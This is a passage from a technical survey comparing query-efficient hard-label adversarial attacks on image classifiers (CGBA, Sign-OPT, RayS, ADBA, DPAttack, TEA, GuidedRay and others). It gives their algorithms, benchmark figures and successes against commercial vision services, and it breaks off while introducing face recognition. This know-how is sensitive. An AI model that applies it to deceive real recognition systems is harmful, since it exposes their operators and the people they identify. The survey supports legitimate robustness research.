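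SurFree can also run targeted attacks, but less effectively than some other methods. On Inception-v4, Xu and colleagues measured a mean distortion of 39.0 for SurFree after 10,000 queries, compared with 33.0 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 18.0 for QEBA. On Swin Transformer, the figures were 29.7, 21.7 and 16.5, respectively.

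## Attacks that allow for a curved boundary

Neither GeoDA nor SurFree is well suited to targeted attacks. Three later methods keep the geometric approach but choose their steps differently, partly to handle curved boundaries.

### A narrow region on a sheet of paper

In a two-dimensional example, the original image is a point and the target class is a disc of radius 1, centred 3 units directly above it. The nearest point of the disc is its lowest one, 2 units from the image. Suppose the attacker has found a boundary point 10 degrees round the disc from there, 2.02 units from the image, and knows the normal at that point exactly. GeoDA searches from the image in the direction of that normal. It overshoots the nearest point and meets the disc 21 degrees round on the other side, 2.10 units from the image. The next step misses the disc completely.

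If the disc has a radius of 4 and its lowest point is still 2 units away, the same search reduces the 10 degrees to 5. The outcome depends on how wide the region is compared with its distance. HopSkipJumpAttack can't miss the disc, because it steps into the region from the boundary point, but it has to take short steps if the region is narrow.

Targeted attacks meet narrow regions more often than untargeted ones because they must reach one particular class. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, used 50 pairs of images to measure the difference, fitting circles to the boundary in the planes that an attack searched. The measured value is the curvature multiplied by the attacker's current distance. On ImageNet, at distances up to 40, the typical value was between 9 and 26 for targeted attacks and between 0.4 and 1.1 for untargeted ones, assuming that Sun's logarithms are natural.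 A circle fitted in one plane is a rough measure, but a tenfold gap at every distance is hard to attribute to error. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### The Tangent Attack

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) changed one step of HopSkipJumpAttack in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*. HopSkipJumpAttack moves a distance R from the boundary point x_B along the estimated normal. Their Tangent Attack moves the same distance from x_B, but in a direction tilted towards the original image.

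All the points at distance R on the misclassified side form a hemisphere around x_B. This hemisphere contains the places the attack could move to and isn't a model of the boundary. The attack picks the point k where a line from the original image just touches the hemisphere, in the plane that contains the original, x_B and the estimated normal ŵ:

k = x_B + R·(e·cos γ + ŵ·sin γ), with γ = arccos(R/d) − α

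Here d is the distance from x_B to the original, α is the angle between the boundary and the line joining those two points, and e is the unit vector along the boundary towards the original. If the boundary is flat and the normal is correct, no other point on the hemisphere leads to a closer boundary point.

For example, suppose the boundary point is 10 units from the original, the nearest part of the boundary is 6 units away, and R is 5. HopSkipJumpAttack's step leads to a new boundary point 7.42 units from the original, and the tangent step leads to one 6.52 units away. If k has the wrong label, the attack halves R and tries again.

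With realistic estimates, the advantage shrinks as the attack goes on. In many dimensions, a rough estimate of the normal is nearly perpendicular to the line back to the original, so α is close to zero. The attack starts step t with R = d/√t, so it leans towards the original by about arcsin(1/√t). This angle is 45 degrees at step 2 but less than 12 degrees at step 25, where the two attacks make almost the same move.

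In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the Tangent Attack had a lower mean distortion than HopSkipJumpAttack after 1,000 queries (58.6 against 63.7), but both were at 8.9 after 10,000. In targeted attacks, the Tangent Attack's mean was still lower after 10,000 queries, at 26.0 against 31.0, having been 78.7 against 93.9 after 1,000.

The theorem covers only flat boundaries. For curved ones, a generalised version of the attack replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid that is narrower along the boundary than along the normal. Its tangent point sits higher above the boundary, so it is more likely to stay misclassified where the boundary rises. On ImageNet, the ellipsoid was only 1.1 times as long as it was wide, and its results differed from the hemisphere's by at most about 3%.

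Ma, Guo and colleagues found the hemisphere slightly better for targeted attacks and the ellipsoid slightly better for untargeted ones. They reason that a target region is narrow and scattered, which makes the boundary smoother locally. Sun's measurements and the plots of targeted boundaries by Reza and colleagues suggest the opposite. The pattern may also not be stable. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Inception-v4 in 2025, the ellipsoid was slightly ahead in targeted attacks too, with a mean of 30.9 against 31.5 after 8,000 queries.

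### The Triangle Attack

The Triangle Attack, which the literature also shortens to "TA", does not estimate the normal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, start from the triangle formed by the original image, the current adversarial image and the next one. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the next image. By the law of sines, the distance d from the original becomes

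d′ = d · sin(α + β) / sin α

The new image is closer whenever β + 2α exceeds 180 degrees. If α is 90 degrees, the formula becomes d·cos β, which describes SurFree's circle. A larger α puts the next image on a flatter arc inside that circle. With β at 30 degrees, the distance falls by 13% when α is 90 degrees and by 18% when α is 95.7 degrees, the largest value allowed.

Each round draws a random low-frequency direction, which fixes a plane through the original and the current image. The attack queries a small β on both sides, usually 11.25 degrees, and drops the direction if both queries fail. Otherwise it bisects up to twice towards a larger β. It raises α by 0.57 degrees after each success and lowers it by a twentieth of that after each failure. *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) calls β the searched angle and α the learned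 angle.

None of this assumes a particular shape for the boundary. But if the boundary is flat, SurFree's circle already gives each query the best chance of success for a given reduction in distance, so adjusting α can improve that chance only where the boundary is curved.

The attack also saves queries by dropping a bad direction after two queries, where SurFree uses six, and by never searching for the exact boundary. When Wang and colleagues added a binary search to the boundary in every round, the success rate fell.

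In tests on 200 ImageNet images with 1,000 queries each, Triangle Attack succeeded on 51.5% of the images for ResNet-18 at the strictest distortion threshold, 3.9, compared with 36.0% for SurFree and 30.5% for GeoDA. Much of its success comes from the choice of directions. The success rate was 3.0% when the attack worked on pixels, 25.5% when it used all frequencies of the cosine transform, and 51.5% when it used only the lowest tenth. A suitably scaled cosine transform preserves lengths and angles, so the triangles are the same in all three cases and only the directions differ.

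On Tencent's commercial image service, with 20 images and the same threshold, the Triangle Attack succeeded on 8 images within 200 queries and GeoDA on 3. After 1,000 queries the counts were 13 and 12.

The attack improves little with more queries. At the strictest threshold, its success rate on ResNet-18 never exceeded 60% within 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, Reza and colleagues found that its median distortion fell only from 6.26 after 1,000 queries to 4.73 after 20,000. The restriction to low frequencies can't fully explain this, because the attack also stalled on CIFAR-10, where they ran every method in the full image space.

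The minimum angle is a likely cause of the stall. On a flat boundary, an 11-degree turn can succeed only if the normal, seen in the search plane, is tilted by at least 5.7 degrees, and late in an attack almost no random direction gives that much tilt. SurFree avoids this by shrinking its angles after failures. Wang and colleagues got past the stall by switching to QEBA's estimate of the normal after 2,000 queries, which raised the success rate to 95% at 7,000 queries.

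### CGBA: SurFree's circle in a better plane

CGBA (curvature-aware geometric black-box attack) searches along the same kind of circle as SurFree. Its circle lies in the plane that contains the original image, the boundary point and the estimated normal to the boundary, whereas SurFree picks a random plane.

1. Estimate the normal at the boundary point from 30√t labelled probes.
2. Take the half of the circle on the side to which the estimate points. Query it at 45 degrees from the direction of the boundary point, then at 67.5, 78.75 and so on, until the classifier returns the correct label (or, in a targeted attack, any label but the target).
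3. Run a binary search over the angle between that point and the boundary point. The crossing becomes the new boundary point.

The semicircle runs from a misclassified point to the original image, so the label must change somewhere along it, however the boundary bends. A ray along the normal might not cross the boundary at all. If the estimated normal points to the wrong side, however, the semicircle may cross the boundary only at the old boundary point, in which case the step doesn't reduce the distance to the original image.

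In the flat model with m dimensions, SurFree's random direction takes roughly seven queries and adds about 1/m to the squared cosine between the current direction and the true normal. CGBA instead estimates the normal from N probes, which adds about 0.64·N/m while the estimate is still rough. CGBA therefore gains over four times as much per query as SurFree, or nearly three times as much in the first step when its search queries are included.

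CGBA also keeps the progress of earlier steps, which GeoDA discards by searching along the new estimate alone. Reza and colleagues compared the two searches on 1,000 images, using the same boundary point and estimate for both. CGBA's semicircular search found a clearly closer point at every number of probes.

The search also tolerates bad estimates of the boundary's normal, since it uses them only to choose the plane and the side. Sun found that on CIFAR-10, with CGBA's usual number of probes, the estimated normal was about 40 degrees from the actual normal within the search plane.

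### CGBA-H: stopping inside a narrow region

Suppose the boundary point on the disc of radius 1 is 45 degrees round from the lowest point, at a distance of 2.40 from the original input. A search from the original input along the exact normal misses the disc. CGBA's semicircle passes through the disc and leaves it on the far side at a distance of 2.12, still farther than the disc's nearest point, which is at 2.

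The variant CGBA-H stops inside the region instead. It tries half the angle between the boundary point's direction and the estimated normal, then a quarter, then an eighth, until a query on the semicircle returns the target label. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the original. On the disc, the first angle (31 degrees) overshoots, the second (15.5 degrees) lands inside, and the binary search ends at a distance of 2.00.

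Reza and colleagues also improve the starting point of targeted attacks. They take 50 images of the target class and, in the direction of each, query the point at the shortest distance found so far. They run a binary search only if that query returns the target label. This lowered the starting distortion from about 85 to below 55 with about 110 extra queries. Other targeted attacks could use the same method.

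### How CGBA compares

Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network. The median distortions were:

| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ViT, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 26.41 | 5.87 | 2.74 |
| Tangent Attack (ellipsoid) | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 28.14 | 6.30 | 2.82 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | 15.39 | 5.84 | 3.38 |
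| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | 8.86 | 6.24 | 5.65 |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | 14.96 | 4.11 | 1.61 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 10.62 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 8.35 | 1.86 | 0.83 |

CGBA-H did best at 1,000 queries and CGBA from 5,000 onwards, which is consistent with the boundary's curvature mattering less as the attacker gets closer. Some of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack and the Tangent Attack comes from drawing its noise from 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, while they searched all 150,528. In a smaller test with 84,672 dimensions, CGBA was behind SurFree after 1,000 queries (10.49 against 8.93, where lower is better) and ahead after 10,000 (1.19 against 1.62).

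For targeted attacks, the comparison included AHA, which centres its random steps on the average of past queries. The medians over 1,000 pairs of images were:

| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ViT, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 | 61.84 | 27.07 | 8.34 |
| Tangent Attack (ellipsoid) | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 | 49.82 | 23.04 | 8.55 |
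| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 | 43.06 | 17.54 | 5.74 |
| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 | 60.03 | 24.46 | 5.48 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 | 42.52 | 16.15 | 4.83 |

On ResNet-50, CGBA was the worst of the five attacks up to 5,000 queries and second best at 20,000. CGBA-H was the best at every query budget, though it beat AHA only narrowly at small ones.

Sun's 2025 retest confirms the gap between the two versions. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 pairs, the mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 89.1 for CGBA and 63.9 for CGBA-H. Sun's own attack, which models the boundary between two known points as a circular arc and searches for the arc's closest point, reached 62.8. Its difference from CGBA-H is too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

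A larger retest by Khine and colleagues in 2026, with 200 images per network, reproduces only part of the original results. The untargeted medians after 10,000 queries were:

| Network | Attack | Reza and colleagues | Khine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3.86 | 3.75 |
| ViT | CGBA | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| VGG16 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| VGG16 | CGBA | 0.69 | 1.41 |
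| ResNet-50 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 2.49 | 3.41 |
| ResNet-50 | CGBA | 0.86 | 5.32 |

In targeted attacks after 10,000 queries, CGBA-H's median on ViT was 8.5, close to the original 8.8, but on ResNet-50 it was 50.9 instead of 9.5. Different trained weights for ResNet-50 could explain some of this gap, but not the results on VGG16, where HopSkipJumpAttack's nearly match the original ones and CGBA's are twice as high. Khine and colleagues list the same initial number of probes, noise size and subspace as the original paper, so the cause is unclear. Until someone finds it, CGBA's lead is well supported on ViT but not on ResNet-50.

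## Attacks that search over directions

HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA and CGBA all keep a boundary point and look for one closer to the original image. A second group of attacks searches over directions from the original image, an approach called ray search. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with an attack named OPT.

### A distance for every direction

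Let x₀ be the original image and θ any direction from it. OPT assigns to θ the distance at which a ray from x₀ first meets another label:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which cl(x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖) ≠ cl(x₀)

In a targeted attack, the ray has to reach an image that the classifier gives the target label, and g is infinite if it never does. The direction with the smallest g leads to the closest adversarial image.

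The distance g to the boundary along a ray usually changes slightly when the ray turns slightly, which gives an attack a slope to follow that the label alone does not. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, for example, g falls from 2r to 1.96r when the cosine of the angle between the ray and the boundary's normal rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Cheng and colleagues show in two-dimensional examples that g can be continuous even for decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

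Exceptions occur where a ray only grazes a region. With the earlier disc of radius 1, centred 3 units away, rays within 19.5 degrees of the direction to the centre reach the disc at distances between 2 and 2.83. Beyond that angle, rays miss the disc and g jumps to infinity. Such jumps are more common when target regions are narrow.

To measure g for the first direction, OPT moves outwards in small steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. A binary search over the whole ray might find a later crossing instead of the first. For later directions, OPT starts from the previous distance and raises or lowers it by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two values. If the previous distance was 10, the gap is about 0.1, and ten halvings narrow it to 0.0001. One measurement therefore takes about a dozen queries.

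To find which way to turn, OPT draws a random vector u and computes the slope

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β

with β = 0.005. It multiplies the slope by u, averages the result over 20 random vectors and moves θ in the opposite direction. Dividing by β multiplies any error in g by 200, so the measurements have to be precise. At a dozen queries each, one average takes about 240.

On ResNet-50, OPT reached a mean distortion of 4.71 after 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 after 123,000 for the Boundary Attack. Unlike the Boundary Attack, OPT also came with a convergence proof. If g is smooth, OPT reaches a point where the gradient of g is close to zero, though this may be only a local minimum.

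### Sign-OPT: one query per trial direction

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the measured slope with its sign. To find out whether g rises or falls in a new direction, the attacker queries the point at the current distance g(θ) in that direction. If the classifier mislabels the point, the new ray has already crossed the boundary, so g has fallen; otherwise g has risen, provided the ray crosses only once.

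Suppose the original image is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the vertical line 6 units to its right. The current direction θ = (0.6, 0.8) meets this line at distance 10. Sign-OPT tries two small changes:

- Adding 0.1 to the second coordinate gives the direction (0.6, 0.9). At distance 10, the query lands on (5.55, 8.32), left of the line, and returns the right label. So g has risen. (Its new value is 10.82, but the attacker doesn't need to know it.)
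- Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate gives (0.7, 0.8). The query lands on (6.59, 7.53) and returns a wrong label, so g has fallen.

The signed sum of the two changes is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). A step of 0.2 in the opposite direction turns θ into (0.8, 0.6), which meets the boundary at a distance of 7.5. Choosing this direction took two queries, but the attack still needs a search to measure the new distance.

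This signed sum resembles the one HopSkipJumpAttack uses to estimate the normal. Here, the probes lie on a sphere around the original image rather than around the boundary point, so the sum estimates only the part of the normal perpendicular to the ray. Its accuracy depends on the number of dimensions in the same way as it does for HopSkipJumpAttack.

Cheng and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needs five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks. They found that HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first but slightly worse in the end, and Xu and colleagues later saw the same pattern. On Inception-v4, mean distortion (lower is better) after 2,000 queries was 48.2 for Sign-OPT and 44.5 for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries, it was 8.8 for Sign-OPT and 11.7 for HopSkipJumpAttack.

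The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT provides little information about real attacks. Its bound on the slope of g contains a term proportional to D/√Q, where Q is the number of trial directions per step. Taking more steps does not reduce this term, which is about 10,600, ignoring constant factors, for a 224-by-224 image and 200 trial directions.

### RayS: searching patterns of signs

The best l-infinity change depends only on the signs of the normal, so *RayS* (Chen, 2020) searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. For such a direction d, g(d) is the smallest r at which x₀ + r·d gets a wrong label.

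Instead of drawing patterns at random, RayS flips whole blocks of signs:

1. Start with +1 everywhere and find the distance to the boundary.
2. Flip the first half of the signs. Keep the flip if it brings the boundary closer, then try the second half.
3. Do the same with quarters, then eighths, and so on.

After 1,022 flips, the attack has worked through all 512 blocks of 294 values, each a little more than one row of one colour channel. Flipping whole blocks works because neighbouring entries of the gradient often have the same sign. The attack needs only one query at the current distance to reject a flip that doesn't help, but a helpful flip requires a binary search of about ten queries.

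Chen also used RayS to test defences. On several networks that had seemed robust, accuracy was as much as 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, a standard white-box attack.

### ADBA: comparing two directions at one distance

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *ADBA* that an attacker can choose between two directions without measuring the distance to the decision boundary along either one. If one direction gives a wrong label at some trial distance and the other does not, the first is better.

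ADBA creates two candidate patterns, A and B, by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately. Suppose the current pattern works at 0.40, and the boundaries for A and B, which the attacker doesn't know, are at 0.27 and 0.34.

- At 0.40, both candidates get a wrong label, so both are at least as good as the current pattern.
- At 0.20, both get the right label.
- At 0.30, A gets a wrong label and B the right one, so A wins.

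The comparison takes six queries, while two binary searches to a precision of 0.001 would take about 18. ADBA records A's distance as 0.30, which is 0.03 too high, but later comparisons can correct it.

The ADBA-md variant chooses its trial distances by the median rather than the midpoint. If each candidate's boundary is equally likely to lie on either side of the trial distance, half of all trials separate the pair, so the attack needs two trials, or four queries, on average. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to measured distances, most of which were close to the current distance. The curve's median is at about 73% of the current distance. In the example, the second trial would be at 0.29, which separates A from B after four queries. Measured averages were between 3.4 and 3.9 queries, but they include pairs that failed at the current distance and so took only two.

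On six ImageNet networks, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.3% of images. It averaged 198 to 686 queries, depending on the network, compared with 470 to 1,244 for RayS.

The l-infinity limit of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels out of 255. Because a sign pattern changes every value, its l2 norm at this limit can be as high as 19.4 on a 224-by-224 image. In untargeted attacks, SurFree and CGBA typically find perturbations with a smaller l2 norm within 1,000 queries, so success rates under an l-infinity limit are a poor guide to how these methods compare in l2.

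### Adding momentum

ARS-OPT, a December 2025 attack by Xu and colleagues, adds momentum to Sign-OPT by keeping a second vector, m, that accumulates earlier estimates of the slope.

1. Mix the current direction with m to get a look-ahead direction: θ̃ = (1 − α)·θ + α·m.
2. From θ̃, try a set of perpendicular random directions with one query each, and add them up with their signs to get a single vector v.
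3. Measure how fast g changes along v, using binary searches.
4. Move from θ̃ against this slope to get the next θ. Move m in the same direction, after scaling the slope up to make up for the part of the gradient that v misses on average.

The scaling factor is about 2,100 for 200 random directions and images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a single estimate contains very little of the gradient. Momentum can help because the errors of separate estimates partly cancel in m, while the part the estimates have in common adds up.

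Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version, the gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is convex, which cannot be true, so the case for momentum depends on experiments. Because g depends only on the direction of θ, not its length, it can be convex only if it is constant. With the vertical line from the earlier example, g is 8.49 at θ = (10, 10) and 6 at θ = (1, 0). Halfway between them, at (5.5, 5), g is 8.11, but convexity would allow at most 7.24.

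A version called ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from 9,408 dimensions, as QEBA does. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the mean l2 distortions were:

| Network and goal | Queries | Sign-OPT | ARS-OPT | ARS-OPT-S | QEBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 2,000 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 2,000 | 53.4 | 41.9 | 23.0 | 31.1 | 29.2 |
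| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 10,000 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 2,000 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 2,000 | 44.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 37.8 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |

Momentum alone made little difference in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, and plain ARS-OPT did worse than GeoDA there up to 8,000 queries. Momentum helped most in long targeted attacks, especially on Swin Transformer. ARS-OPT-S beat SurFree in every test. It also beat GeoDA at every budget on Swin Transformer and from 4,000 queries on Inception-v4.

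If the attacker has substitute models, the variant PARS-OPT adds their gradients to the random directions. In untargeted attacks with two substitutes, its means after 2,000 queries were 9.9 on Inception-v4 and 12.7 on Swin Transformer, the lowest in the comparison. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT-S did better than PARS-OPT without using any substitute.

### Choosing a better starting direction

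RayS and ADBA start by brightening every value equally. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) introduced DPAttack, which uses the original image to choose a better starting direction without any queries. DPAttack divides the image into blocks, usually of 4 to 16 pixels, and measures how much each wave pattern of the cosine transform varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variation, turns it back into pixels and keeps only the signs.

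On ResNet-50, the median l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069 in these directions, 0.341 in directions of Gaussian noise and 0.533 in RayS's starting direction. The paper attributes the shorter distance to a strong correlation between how much a pattern varies in the image and how sensitive the network is to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 is most sensitive to changes in brightness, and for brightness the correlation was only 0.03.

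DPAttack also groups the signs differently from RayS, whose fixed blocks cut across the patches of equal sign in the starting pattern. DPAttack treats each run of equal signs as one unit, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of 150,528 values. It then compares groups of these units in pairs, much as ADBA does.

DPAttack's new start and new grouping depend on each other. In tests on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from its usual start and on 77.0% from DPAttack's. Using both changes raised the rate to 85.5%.

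The main test used 200 images, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a version of DPAttack that chooses its block size during the attack. The success rates were:

| Network | Queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| ViT-B-32 | 50 | 10.5% | 17.0% | 30.0% |
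| ViT-B-32 | 100 | 22.0% | 35.5% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B-32 | 1,000 | 71.0% | 85.5% | 92.5% |

By 5,000 queries, DPAttack and ADBA performed almost equally well. Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries, so a fixed size is better for the smallest budgets. On ResNet-50, the attack with a fixed size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries. However, that size had the best results in the tests, so the figure slightly overstates how well a size chosen in advance would do.

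With the same limit, DPAttack succeeded on every image tested on Google Cloud Vision, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's image service, DPAttack succeeded on 75% and ADBA on 33%. DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries each.

DPAttack also did well in l2. On ResNet-50, it brought the distortion below 5 on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 26.0% for SurFree and 18.0% for CGBA. SurFree's result is close to the 31% that Maho and colleagues measured on ResNet-18, but CGBA's success rates look too low. After 5,000 queries, its distortion was below 5 on only 34% of images, whereas Reza and colleagues reported a median distortion of 1.44 for the same budget. If their figures are right, CGBA-H roughly matches DPAttack at 1,000 queries, and CGBA beats it at 5,000.

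### Keeping the edges of the target image

In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) argue that a targeted attack wastes queries if it estimates the boundary's direction while the image is still far from the original. Their attack, TEA, keeps the target image's edges, which networks rely on to recognise objects, and changes the smoother areas first. It does not search over rays.

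TEA marks the edges with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes, and blurs the result into a mask M with values near 1 at edges and near 0 elsewhere. Each step moves the current image x towards the original x₀:

x ← x + α·(x₀ − x)·(1 − M)

The multiplication by 1 − M is done pixel by pixel. TEA makes each step 10% larger than the last for as long as the image keeps the target label. After the first failure, it applies the same idea to small random patches where the two images still differ a lot, fading the change towards each patch's border to avoid creating new edges. It switches to CGBA-H after 25 failures in a row, which happened after 550 to 600 queries on average.

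For 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images, the median l2 distortions were:

| Network | Queries | AHA | CGBA-H | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| ViT | 1,000 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 38.5 |
| ViT | 5,000 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.5 |
| ViT | 20,000 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

TEA has a clear lead at 1,000 queries, but most of it is gone by 5,000. The paper also reports that TEA needs an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance by 60%, which is hard to reconcile with its medians. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack was still at a distance of 86.8 after 1,000 queries, so a 60% reduction would mean reaching about 35 or more, depending on the starting distance. TEA's median was still 46.8 after 500 queries. The average may include only pairs that reached the target.

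Published results for CGBA-H on ResNet-50 conflict, and Swaminathan and Akgün's median of 10.2 after 10,000 queries supports Reza and colleagues' original figure over Khine and colleagues' much higher one. HopSkipJumpAttack's median of 79.6 after 20,000 queries is ten times what Reza and colleagues found, so something was probably wrong with that run.

### Trying more varied directions

RayS struggles with targeted attacks because few sign patterns lead to the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding such a pattern. It takes an image of the target class and changes it at random by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or shifting its colours. It then subtracts the image under attack and keeps the signs of the difference.

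GuidedRay then tests the pattern with one query, scaling it so that its l2 norm equals that of the difference between the two images. If the images are 78 apart, each of the 150,528 values changes by 0.2. If the query returns the target label, GuidedRay runs a binary search and continues with RayS's block flips. Otherwise, it tries another pattern.

Variety matters more than the quality of individual patterns. In tests on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 similar patterns with sets of 200 varied ones. The share of patterns that could reach the target class was 38% in the similar sets and 40% in the varied ones, but the share of sets with at least one such pattern rose from 73% to 98%.

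On CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. The next-best attacks were RayS at 1,000 queries (14.1%) and Bounce at 5,000 (69.5%). On ImageNet, against DenseNet-121 with a limit of 0.2, GuidedRay reached 24.6% and 40.2%, compared with 18.3% and 35.5% for HopSkipJumpAttack, while RayS never succeeded. Giving GuidedRay 30 images of the target class instead of one raised its success rate at 5,000 queries to 77.4%.

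The ImageNet limit is very loose, since a full pattern of that size can move the image nearly as far from the original as an unrelated photograph would be. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. On ImageNet, the one-query test accepted 47.2% of patterns, but a scan of 200 distances along such rays found the target class for only 10.1%, when it should have found at least about as many. The scan kept all pixel values between 0 and 1, but the formula for the one-query test does not, so some accepted points may not be valid images.

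In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS were level, with 67.6% each at 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.03.

### Which attack leads

No single test covers all the recent attacks, so the ranking depends on the norm, the budget and which rivals the researchers included. For attackers without substitute models, the evidence points to these leaders:

| Goal and norm | Queries | Leader | Networks | Important rivals not tested |
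|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, l-infinity | 50 to 1,000 | DPAttack | ResNet-50, ViT-B-32 | GeoDA |
| Untargeted, l2 | 100 to 500 | DPAttack | ResNet-50, ViT-B-32 | GeoDA, QEBA, ARS-OPT-S |
| Untargeted, l2 | 10,000 | ARS-OPT-S on Swin Transformer; QEBA, ARS-OPT-S and CGBA-H nearly tied on Inception-v4 | Inception-v4, Swin Transformer | DPAttack, CGBA |
| Targeted, l2 | 1,000 | TEA | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG16, ViT | QEBA, ARS-OPT-S |
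| Targeted, l2 | 20,000 | ARS-OPT-S | Inception-v4, Swin Transformer | TEA |
| Targeted, l-infinity | 500 to 5,000 | GuidedRay | ResNet-50 (CIFAR), DenseNet-121 | ADBA, CGBA-H, TEA |

Neither GeoDA nor SurFree leads any of these comparisons, but the l-infinity tests did not include GeoDA. Rahmati and colleagues reported a median perturbation of 0.022 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, so GeoDA got below the usual limit of 0.05 on more than half of their images. In the DPAttack tests, HopSkipJumpAttack had a success rate of only 20.5% after 1,000 queries and 21.0% after 5,000. HopSkipJumpAttack's weak results are therefore poor evidence that estimating the normal fails in this norm.

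## What ArcFace changes in the geometry

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A face recogniser has to deal with people who were not in its training data, so it compares faces with one another. ArcFace, a widely used method for training such systems, belongs to a family of methods that produces the best current results, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). These methods train a network to leave a wide gap, or margin, between different people. The margin does not necessarily make a system harder to attack.

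### Faces as points on a sphere

The network takes a cropped face, usually of 112 by 112 pixels (37,632 values), and computes an embedding, typically a vector of 512 numbers. Rescaling the embedding to length one places it on the surface of a sphere. If φ(x) is the rescaled embedding of image x, the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos θ = φ(x)·φ(x′)

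The straight-line distance between the embeddings contains the same information as the cosine of the angle θ between them, because the squared distance is 2 − 2·cos θ. At 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the distance is 1.

Face recognisers perform two tasks. In verification, the system compares a new image with one enrolled photo and decides whether they show the same person. In identification, it compares the image with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the closest match. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) treats identification as ordinary classification with one class per enrolled person. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a series of verifications, one for each person in the gallery. Many systems also require the closest match to pass a threshold and otherwise report the person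 as unknown.

### The ArcFace loss

During training there is a fixed list of people, and the network learns by assigning each image to one of them. Each person j has a centre W_j on the sphere, which training adjusts along with the network. Let θ_j be the angle between an image's embedding and W_j, and let y be the correct person. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, define the loss for one image as

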